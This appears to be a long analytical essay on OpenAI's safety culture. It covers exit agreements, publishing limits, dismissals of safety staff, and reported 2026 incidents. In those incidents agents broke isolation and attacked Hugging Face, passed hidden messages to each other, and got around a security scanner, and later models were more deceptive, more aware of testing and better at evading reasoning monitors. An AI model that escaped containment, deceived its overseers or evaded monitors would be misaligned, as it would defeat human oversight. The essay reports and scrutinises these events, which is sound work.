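But on the next page of the 2024 return, where nonprofits describe their accomplishments, OpenAI still lists grants for alignment and safety research, the creation of the Safety and Security Committee, two papers on red teaming, and a method for teaching models the text of their safety rules. Safety takes up more of this description than it did the year before. The 2023 list doesn't mention the superalignment team, although OpenAI had founded it that year with great publicity.

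Brundage described OpenAI's mission in almost the same words as the shorter version in October 2024, so that wording wasn't new when it appeared on the 2024 return, dated 17 November 2025. The return also dropped the description of OpenAI as unconstrained by a need to make money, and that deletion may be more revealing. OpenAI had just completed its restructuring and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it could hardly keep describing itself that way.

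Neither return can show whether OpenAI cut its safety work. They cover the nonprofit, which reported one employee and about $7.8 million in expenses for 2024, while the researchers and chips belong to the business it oversees. The mission's wording still matters somewhat, because directors must now decide safety questions based on the mission alone. The shorter version implies safety, since an AI that killed large numbers of people would not benefit humanity. But a director who wanted to delay a risky release would find that easier if the mission still included the word "safely".

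## Exit agreements, publishing limits and dismissals

A director who wants to delay a risky release needs employees who will say it is risky. Since 2024, OpenAI has repeatedly clashed with its safety staff over what they may say and to whom. The early disputes concerned people who had left or wanted to publish. In the most recent one, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, at least one of whom says talking to outsiders was his job.

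### The exit agreements

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, which vests in stages. Vested equity is pay already earned, and employees normally keep it when they leave a company. On 17 May 2024, the day Leike explained his resignation, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI gave departing employees a release to sign, with a non-disparagement clause. The clause forbade them to criticize the company for the rest of their lives or to mention that the clause existed. If they refused to sign, they could lose all their vested equity, which was often worth millions of dollars.

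OpenAI could also put less obvious pressure on departing employees by limiting their ability to sell their equity. The equity didn't trade on any exchange, so they could sell it only at sales the company arranged. In documents that Piper described the following week, OpenAI warned those who wouldn't sign that they might be excluded from these sales. A former employee who was excluded might never be able to sell equity that was valuable on paper.

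The secrecy term made the arrangement hard to expose, because anyone who had signed would break the agreement by describing it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, hadn't signed. He resigned in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. In August 2024, he told Fortune that his concerns began before the board dispute of November 2023, but that the removal of safety-focused directors confirmed them. By his account, the equity he expected to lose made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth, and he was willing to give it up so that he could criticize the company later.

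Altman replied on X on 18 May that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the provision but should have, and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and released former employees from it, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them.

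Altman's claim of ignorance is hard to check. Piper found his signature on corporate documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI the power to cancel vested equity. Executives sign long documents they haven't read, so the signature doesn't prove that he lied. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told her that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, and he took responsibility for the delay. But people who already distrusted Altman could recall that in 2019 he denied that Microsoft's contract contained a veto over mergers.

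The clause covered everyone who left, so it is poor evidence of hostility to safety researchers in particular. But it makes other farewells from before late May 2024 as hard to interpret as Sutskever's.

### The right to warn

OpenAI's reversal left its confidentiality agreements in force. Unlike a non-disparagement clause, which can stop people from criticizing a company even on the basis of public facts, a confidentiality agreement lets them criticize it but not reveal the internal facts that might make their criticism persuasive.

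On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and others published an open letter about this second restriction. Platformer counted eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind among the signatories. According to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, the signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns outside their companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems* reported that they also argued that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about their systems and can't be relied on to share it voluntarily. Ordinary whistleblower laws offered them little help because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and in 2024 releasing a dangerous AI model was often legal.

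The letter, which VentureBeat reprinted, asked companies not to ban criticism about risks or punish it by withholding equity. It also asked for an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organization with relevant expertise. It said staff should be free to criticize openly as long as they protected trade secrets, and that companies shouldn't retaliate against someone who published confidential information about a risk after other channels had failed.

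That last request is difficult for any company to grant, since the employee would decide when the other channels had failed, and nobody can take back a published secret. The signatories partly anticipated this problem by accepting that people should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed. A company with a good process would therefore rarely face a public disclosure.

Platformer noted that the group called OpenAI reckless but offered few details. *The Open Letter*, an article from CASMI, a machine intelligence safety center at Northwestern University, criticized the signatories for worrying about "a piece of paper they signed" instead of warning the public about bias, misinformation and loss of control. This is a little unfair, because the paper they signed prevented them from giving details. But OpenAI had by then lifted its ban on criticism, and the signatories could have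 said more about the risks without revealing secrets.

OpenAI responded that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial". It also pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and its new Safety and Security Committee, Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports. Both were inside the company, and Altman then sat on the committee. The signatories had also asked for a route to someone outside. In July, five senators noted that OpenAI's code of conduct required its suppliers to protect whistleblowers from retaliation and asked whether OpenAI did so itself, according to the letter from the Office of Senator Schatz.

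California later turned part of the request into law with SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. It protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents at advanced AI companies when they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to deal with it. The 2024 letter had also asked for a route to independent experts, but the law doesn't cover reports to private evaluators, an omission that became important in 2026.

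### Limits on publishing

Employees need the company's approval to publish research. When Brundage left in October 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. He also thought that people would take his warnings more seriously if he left, because "claims to this effect are often dismissed as hype when they come from industry", a problem that OpenAI could not have solved by relaxing its rules.

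Brundage's resignation post was milder than Fortune's summary. He wrote that some constraints on publishing are reasonable in industry and that he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy. But he said the company had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to write about everything he considered important. His complaint is credible partly because he accepted that some review was justified.

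Kokotajlo told Fortune that there was a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and that the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. Researchers can still publish under such a system, but they have to satisfy colleagues whose job is to protect the company's reputation. They may not submit some papers because they expect them to be rejected, so outsiders can't measure the effect by counting rejections.

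Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher who left OpenAI in 2025, told colleagues in a farewell message that his team was moving away from real research and "functioning as a de facto advocacy arm for OpenAI". Windows Central, relaying a report in WIRED, wrote that at least two researchers had left over concerns that the company had become too guarded about research that showed AI in a negative light. Kwon rejected the criticism in an internal memo, arguing that OpenAI is not only a research institution but also puts AI into the world, so it should build solutions as well as point out problems.

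Kwon's argument supports publishing solutions alongside bad news, but it doesn't justify withholding the bad news until a solution exists. The case also makes the publishing limits look less like opposition to safety research and more like an effort to protect OpenAI's reputation. A study predicting that AI will destroy jobs has little to do with human extinction, but it could embarrass OpenAI in much the same way as research on extinction risk, and a company worried about its image would want control over both.

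### Earlier dismissals

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. The ally was Aschenbrenner, a member of the superalignment team.

In a podcast that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo about what he saw as OpenAI's terrible security and shared it with board members, and that the company told him the memo was a major reason for firing him. He said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about safety that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive, and that sharing safety ideas this way was normal at the time. He had also declined to sign the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return. OpenAI later told the *New York Times* that the security concerns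 he raised had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his claims about its work. In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi thought the story looked bad for OpenAI if true and complete, but warned that Aschenbrenner might have left things out.

The reasons for another dismissal are just as disputed. In February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive after she opposed plans to allow AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Erotica on a chatbot is also very different from the dangers that traditional AI safety is mostly about.

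### Korbak, Wang and Balesni

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said that day that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Press reports suggested that some of the material might have gone to an outside AI safety organization, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026).

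Korbak and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's investigation of its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. METR published a detailed report in late August.

The three described their careers in an open letter on 8 October (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). Korbak worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI to study chain-of-thought monitorability, or how well people can catch a model's misbehavior by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. He helped trace why this became harder with OpenAI's Astra models. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and was among the first to notice models becoming aware that they were being tested. Wang led a team at the UK's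 AI Security Institute and then co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

Each of them gave a different account of the dismissal. Korbak said that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI gave him nothing in writing, but he wrote that he was told the reason was "the way I communicated with METR". He added that talking to METR was his job.

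Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but they didn't. This explains why she could still open the account, but her explanation, as summarized in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), leaves open whether she read anything there that she shouldn't have.

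Balesni believes OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Aschenbrenner had said much the same about his own document. Neither man disputes that he shared material outside OpenAI. In both cases the researcher decided what was sensitive, and the company may have disagreed.

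### The letter and OpenAI's reply

The three addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council, saying that these bodies oversee safety at the company. They also posted it publicly, so current employees could read it.

They denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about concerns over monitoring the latest Astra model. They also denied any impropriety with METR. They asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models' reasoning and to keep its promise to place outside evaluators inside the company. They feared OpenAI might use their dismissal to end or restrict its work with METR. That hasn't happened so far, at least formally, and in November OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors.

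Most of the letter's argument doesn't depend on why OpenAI fired them. An outside auditor usually relies on somebody inside to find documents, explain them and point out what else might be relevant. That person often has to guess how much to disclose. If people are fired for telling an auditor too much but never for telling it too little, the next contact will hold back when in doubt, and the auditor may not realize that anything is missing. Korbak and colleagues wrote that conduct considered normal in September now seemed to be grounds for dismissal, leaving everyone "guessing where the line is".

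OpenAI also has a legitimate interest in keeping some information confidential. Details of how its agents broke out could help an attacker, and knowing how it trains its models would help competitors. If a contact gives an auditor more than the two organizations agreed on, other AI companies might also become less willing to admit auditors at all. An executive's email account needs protection for more ordinary reasons.

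OpenAI responded on 9 October that it had parted ways with the three after "a thorough investigation" found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

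This reply contradicts Balesni more directly than it contradicts Korbak. If Korbak sent METR something he should have kept confidential, OpenAI could regard that as mishandling information, and he could still truthfully say the company fired him over METR. They would then disagree about whether his job allowed it. Balesni's claim is about motive, and OpenAI flatly denies it.

Reactions came quickly, although outsiders knew little. On the day of the first report, Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) quoted a campaigner who contrasted Altman's call for slower AI development with the alleged firing of "the very people hired to keep us safe". *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reported that the three employees do say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety. But the whistleblower label fits Korbak's own account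 poorly, because he says he was doing an assigned job with an auditor OpenAI had invited in.

### What outsiders can check

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and accused them of breaking its rules on information. OpenAI's engagement of METR and METR's report are also public. Almost everything else depends on records that outsiders haven't seen. On 23 October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) described an ongoing disagreement about how staff may work with outside evaluators, and no court ruling or settlement appears to have resolved it since.

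The missing evidence is fairly specific. METR has its side of the correspondence with Korbak and knows what it asked him for. OpenAI's access logs should show whether and when anyone used Wang's account to read the executive's email, and the IT department should have a record of her request. Someone would need to compare the documents Balesni shared with the originals. The written policies would help in all three cases but wouldn't be enough, because the researchers say they followed the working norms of the time, and companies often tolerate habits that their written rules forbid.

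Even if a violation were proven, OpenAI might have enforced the rule because it wanted to get rid of the researchers. An investigator could check what happened to employees who broke the same rules but had not raised safety concerns. The researchers' account would become much more plausible if those employees received a warning, as would OpenAI's if it fired them too.

Employers commonly stay quiet about dismissals to protect former employees' privacy and avoid lawsuits, so OpenAI's refusal to give details doesn't show that it has something to hide. But OpenAI has publicly accused three named people of misconduct, and they can't rebut an accusation that it won't specify. It could let its Safety and Security Committee, or an outsider both sides accept, examine the evidence and publish a conclusion without revealing the secrets.

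### Whether the remark can explain a dismissal

The Decoder used Altman's "vibes" remark to explain why safety researchers chose to leave, but Korbak, Wang and Balesni were dismissed. The remark could apply to them only if Altman's attitude made managers quicker to suspect safety staff or slower to forgive them. That is possible, but the three published accounts of the dismissals don't mention Altman making the decision, and Korbak says the head of safety told him about it.

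The three also don't fit the school of thought that Altman was presumably describing. They studied current models, built practical ways to monitor them and worked with outside testers. Zvi would call much of this mundane alignment, the kind OpenAI favors. The letter calls OpenAI special and says its authors are "immensely proud" to have worked there. If they lost their jobs because of a clash of outlook, it was probably over how much outsiders should know.

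The remark is a little more relevant to Kokotajlo and Brundage, who chose to leave. Kokotajlo had the traditional safety worry that AGI would come soon and OpenAI wasn't ready for it, and the company then tried to buy his silence through its exit agreement. Brundage wanted to write about AGI readiness with less review of his drafts. An executive who liked such people might have tried harder to keep them, but the company's lawyers would still have written the exit agreements and its communications department would still have reviewed the research.

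## What OpenAI did about safety after the remark

Altman told Farrow and Marantz that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". Between July and November 2026, the company twice stopped some of its training, shelved a model and agreed to let outside evaluators work in its offices. Those steps go well beyond "safety-adjacent" work, but most of them followed an accident.

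The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first among AI companies for assessing risk, because the company already ran a broad set of tests and worked with a range of outside testers. Anthropic received the highest overall grade.

### The July escape and the August pause

The attack on Hugging Face began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. The company had reduced their safeguards for the test, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, then into Hugging Face's, although nobody had told them to target it. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that agents supposed to work separately had left each other messages in a shared software service. OpenAI began its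 security response on 5 July, a day after that service became unstable and stopped, so the outage may have alerted the company before any monitor did.

In another case that summer, a new model built to work for long stretches deliberately got around a security scanner. OpenAI stopped its staff from using the model and wrote new tests based on such incidents.

On 18 August OpenAI announced a larger pause. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success, on the newest model it planned to release. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was also holding back its largest planned training run. Heath wrote in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that it had moved resources towards safety. The new monitoring will also keep using compute.

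OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra, its next major model, might be "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in the company's rules. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at this level needs adequate safeguards during development, even if the company never releases it. So in August OpenAI was partly following a rule that predated Altman's remark by a year.

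The pause delayed Astra's release only briefly. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was the company's first at the Critical level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it that month with stronger safeguards.

### Agreeing with Amodei

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of rogue agents might be able to take over the internet. Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Amodei uses "pacing" to mean improving models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, not stopping development. Altman also promised to give outside evaluators access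 to OpenAI, as Amodei had just done for Anthropic.

Altman was under heavy pressure that week. An Anthropic employee had resigned with a public warning of possible doom, and Berkowitz describes a surge of outrage among the public and in Congress. But OpenAI had already taken much the same position three days before Amodei's essay. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote as OpenAI's chief global affairs officer that the company would slow or stop work on systems it couldn't sufficiently safeguard, and he called for shared standards on when everyone should do so.

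Lehane also endorsed four California bills and admitted that OpenAI had not backed some of them before. The endorsements were a real change from the lobbying that Casey Newton criticized in April, but they came late. The legislature had already passed all four bills, and only the governor's decision remained.

The statement on pacing did not by itself require Altman to give anything up, and Berkowitz doubted that companies with so much money at stake would restrain themselves while unsure what their competitors would do. Under the merge-and-assist clause of 2018, OpenAI alone would have stopped competing. By 2026 it wanted everyone to slow down, which is much easier for a leading company to accept because nobody overtakes it.

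### The second pause and the shelved model

On 20 September, eight days after Altman's statement, an agent in training exploited a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot, 日本時事新聞 reports. Monitoring software detected the activity within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to halt the job. In another pause, it then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

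OpenAI paused even though the known harm was trivial, and it later said that pausing had hurt it competitively, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). On 23 October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that the company would no longer give its most advanced models any internet access during training.

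This time a monitor caught the breach, so OpenAI had evidently learned something since July. It has also built a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though this wouldn't help much if people spent two hours deciding whether to give the order. OpenAI has removed that delay for internet access, at least, and a detected connection now stops the job automatically.

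The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra during the same pause. It had planned to release the model in October, but Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September. *The Wall Street Journal* found that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorized.

This decision is more informative about OpenAI than either pause, because the company gave up a product launch over test results, whereas the pauses followed breaches it could hardly ignore. Jain had taken over only that summer, in a reorganization that critics feared would weaken the safety staff, but her team's tests could evidently still stop a release. It is not known whether she had to fight for the decision.

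### How a safety case works

On 28 September, the day of the Reuters report, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases, the structured arguments for a system's safety that Jasmine Wang worked on. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies them to AI and says that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough both to develop and to deploy.

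Suppose a company wants to train a model that is very good at hacking. To support its main claim, that the training won't cause serious harm, it could argue that the model can't reach outside computers, that it wouldn't try to, or that somebody would notice and stop it in time. Each argument needs its own evidence, such as failed attempts to break the containment, results from alignment tests, or drills for the people watching the monitors. A reviewer then looks for the weakest of the three arguments, or for a single fault that would defeat two at once.

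In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI says it relies on isolation, monitoring and alignment, and changes the balance between them as more people use a model. During research it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring because, it says, alignment alone can't yet be trusted to prevent harm. When staff begin using a model for their work, it can reach the internet, OpenAI's source code and its internal Slack, so the company has to rely more on alignment. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests, including some by outsiders for its most capable models. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage.

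Safety cases partly address Miles Brundage's 2025 complaint about the burden of proof. With a safety case, the developer has to show that going ahead is safe, and a lack of evidence counts against the model.

OpenAI hasn't fully adopted this standard yet. It says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally, that documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Altman had set a stricter rule two weeks earlier, when he told Fortune that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case (*Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). Taken literally, his rule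 would have made it hard to resume training on 1 October, three days after OpenAI described safety cases as something it was still working towards.

### Who can overrule whom

Under the 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, recommends what safeguards a model needs before release. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, so the people who write or review a safety case don't make the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions, and it keeps that role under the November document.

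Altman and his executives can overrule their safety advisers, and only the board can overrule Altman. The board went further in 2023 and fired him, but he was reinstated within days. The current directors have a clearer legal duty to put the mission first, but there is no public case of them stopping a launch that executives wanted. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra isn't such a case, since management announced it.

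### The embedded assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to act as embedded assessors. Each assessor agrees on a question with the company, works on site with access to systems that outsiders normally don't see, and publishes a report. The assessors might give the directors a second source of information.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, in which Transluce will check whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception and similar behavior. Transluce's staff can read models' raw reasoning, transcripts of past training runs and safety case documents. But OpenAI keeps considerable control. It approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and sees the report before publication so that it can ask for redactions. Transluce can say publicly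 if a restriction affected its conclusions. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers the computing costs.

Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious limit because 日本時事新聞 reports that an internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, was mainly responsible for the July attack. If Transluce found a similar problem in such a model, the public report would omit it, but the Safety and Security Committee would see it in the complete version. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee.

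Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI. They will study whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, whether training encourages this, and whether anyone could detect such attempts in the models' reasoning. Apollo, too, may publicly explain the limits it worked under. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for disputes and the timing of publication.

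An assessor can only inform the people who can stop a training run or a release, and it may embarrass the company if they do nothing.

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read the company's Slack. Only two seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell the company before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had dismissed weeks earlier, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was now quietly abandoning. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

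OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce says both sides intend a broader assessment in early 2027. OpenAI's response is a reasonable defense of a pilot, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more in September.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and said nobody had forced OpenAI to adopt the program, but he agreed that it falls short of the pledge. He also noted that OpenAI described the program as meeting commitments under a White House accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. If OpenAI had already made those commitments to the government, the program was less voluntary than he suggests.

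### GPT-6.2 Astra

In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the shelved model. The company said in its announcement that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, it more often failed to mention something that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions in its coding tool by adding instructions.

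The system card, which Zvi quotes, contains more worrying results. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both results weaken the case that the model is safe, because they make good test scores and a lack of alerts from monitors weaker evidence. After shelving one model over alignment, OpenAI released another that was about as well aligned as the model already on sale and in some ways harder to check.

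### What Altman said about safety after April

Altman came closest to repeating his remark in an interview with the podcaster David Senra on 23 August, five days after OpenAI announced its first pause. According to a Chinese transcript, 凤凰网's *OpenAI创始人最新万字访谈实录* (2026), he rejected both the "accelerationist" and "safety" labels and again argued for iterative deployment, that is, working out safety through iteration in the real world.

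Altman sounded more alarmed by mid-September. He told Fortune that the July escape was OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call, and that the company had to be willing to pause or to withhold its most powerful systems. He also said he had had "almost a decade" to prepare for this moment. These statements are closer to his views in 2015 than to his joke about AI waking up and deciding to be evil.

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's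 control over its future. The traditional school wants alignment solved first, but Altman was now saying that even solving it might not be enough.

In the same post, Altman and Brockman called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Altman wrote on X that the limits can rise as confidence in safety measures grows. Landymore found it comical that a warning about AI's pace came from a man in a position to slow things down. In a commentary with the same title as the post, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

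Downes has a point, because OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit would be or what a developer would have to show to pass it. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, but a score can't show whether people can monitor the model. Still, a limit that moves can stop a company if someone independent decides when to move it. OpenAI has been told it could simply slow down, and it answers that a company holding back alone may lose ground to its competitors.

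Altman is not known to have withdrawn the remark. He may not think he needs to, since a person can share the fears of traditional AI safety researchers without enjoying their company.

### A change of outlook or a response to accidents

One reading of these eight months is that OpenAI moved towards the people who had left. It now applies strict safety requirements during training, before there is a product to release. It gave up a launch over alignment tests, paused without waiting for its competitors, and let in outsiders who can publish. Lehane even wrote that the company aims to build automated AI researchers that work on alignment under human supervision, which was the superalignment team's plan. (They would also work on making AI more capable.)

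The other reading is that OpenAI reacted to accidents and outside pressure but kept its method of learning from deployment. The timing supports this, since the pauses came after the July attack and the September breach, and Altman's promise to evaluators came hours after Amodei's, in a week of public anger. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI listed "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles" among its core principles, and its later conduct fits that description. It builds tests from incidents and lets staff use a model before public release so that it can learn from their experience.

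The first reading better explains what OpenAI did, though the second better explains its timing. The two can be reconciled, since a company that sincerely believes in learning from failure should become more cautious after a failure like July's. David Robinson, who resigned two days after the second pause ended, objected to needing the failures at all. To answer him, OpenAI would have to hold back a model before anything had gone wrong, and make a real sacrifice to do so. GPT-6.1 Astra is the nearest example so far, but OpenAI had already had two breaches by then, and it was selling a replacement by November.

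## How many left and how other laboratories compare

Simon introduced David Robinson on NPR as the latest technology worker to quit over AI safety. Few people have tried to count the safety staff who have left OpenAI, though so many have gone that each resignation looks like further evidence of a pattern. The best-known figure is from August 2024, and no one seems to have published a comparable one for 2025 or 2026.

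### Kokotajlo's estimate

Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left. He meant work on techniques for keeping a future AGI from causing a catastrophe, so the estimate leaves out people who worked only on the safety of current models. Kokotajlo was by then a critic of the company, though he still had friends doing this work there. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record, and Goldman doesn't report that the company disputed the numbers.

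Fourteen out of 30 is 47 percent, but by October, Obsolete's *End of an Era* had changed Goldman's "nearly half" to "more than half". It is also unclear whether Kokotajlo counted people who stayed at OpenAI but moved to other work when the superalignment team closed.

Fourteen departures mean little unless we know how many people usually leave OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported in September that only three of the eleven cofounders remained, and most of those who had gone were not safety specialists. The company was also growing fast, from 770 employees when the board dismissed Altman to 1,700 less than a year later, according to Obsolete. A company that doubles in size will have more resignations even if employees are no unhappier, so a growing number of departures doesn't show that safety staff leave at an unusual rate.

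### Retention across the industry

The most widely quoted comparison comes from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers with its own data platform and promotes that platform in the report. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, SignalFire's retention figure is the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the company two years later. Zeki Data, a British data company, counted how many researchers and engineers each company hired for every one who left, and Nolan (2026) reported the results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

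| Company | Recruits still there after two years | Hires per departure, 2025 | Yearly growth in research staff since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (mid-2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 | not given |

Zeki's ratio makes companies that hire quickly look better at keeping staff, but its growth figures allow a rough correction. Suppose OpenAI started 2025 with 100 researchers and engineers and, growing at its usual rate, ended the year with 97 more. If it hired 5.7 people for each one who left, about 21 left. The same calculation gives about 7 for Anthropic. These are estimates, because Zeki relies on public information and leaves out managers and executives, but OpenAI seems to lose technical staff about three times as fast as Anthropic.

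If a third of OpenAI's recruits leave within two years, based on the retention figures, a typical group of 30 would lose about four people in eight months. Kokotajlo estimated that the group he counted lost about 14 between January and August 2024. Even if he overcounted by five, that would be more than double the expected number. Safety staff probably did leave OpenAI unusually fast that year, although a small group whose leaders have resigned and whose team has closed is likely to lose people for almost any reason.

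Nobody can repeat the exercise for 2026. Roon says the alignment team is large but gives no number, and OpenAI and the *Financial Times* disagree on whether Preparedness is still a team. Even total headcounts are vague. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had more than 2,500 employees, while in November *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported more than 5,000.

### The people who left OpenAI

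The best-documented departures involve safety staff and research leaders with close ties to safety work. A dash means that the next employer is unclear.

| Who | Left | Role | Stated reason | Next employer | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
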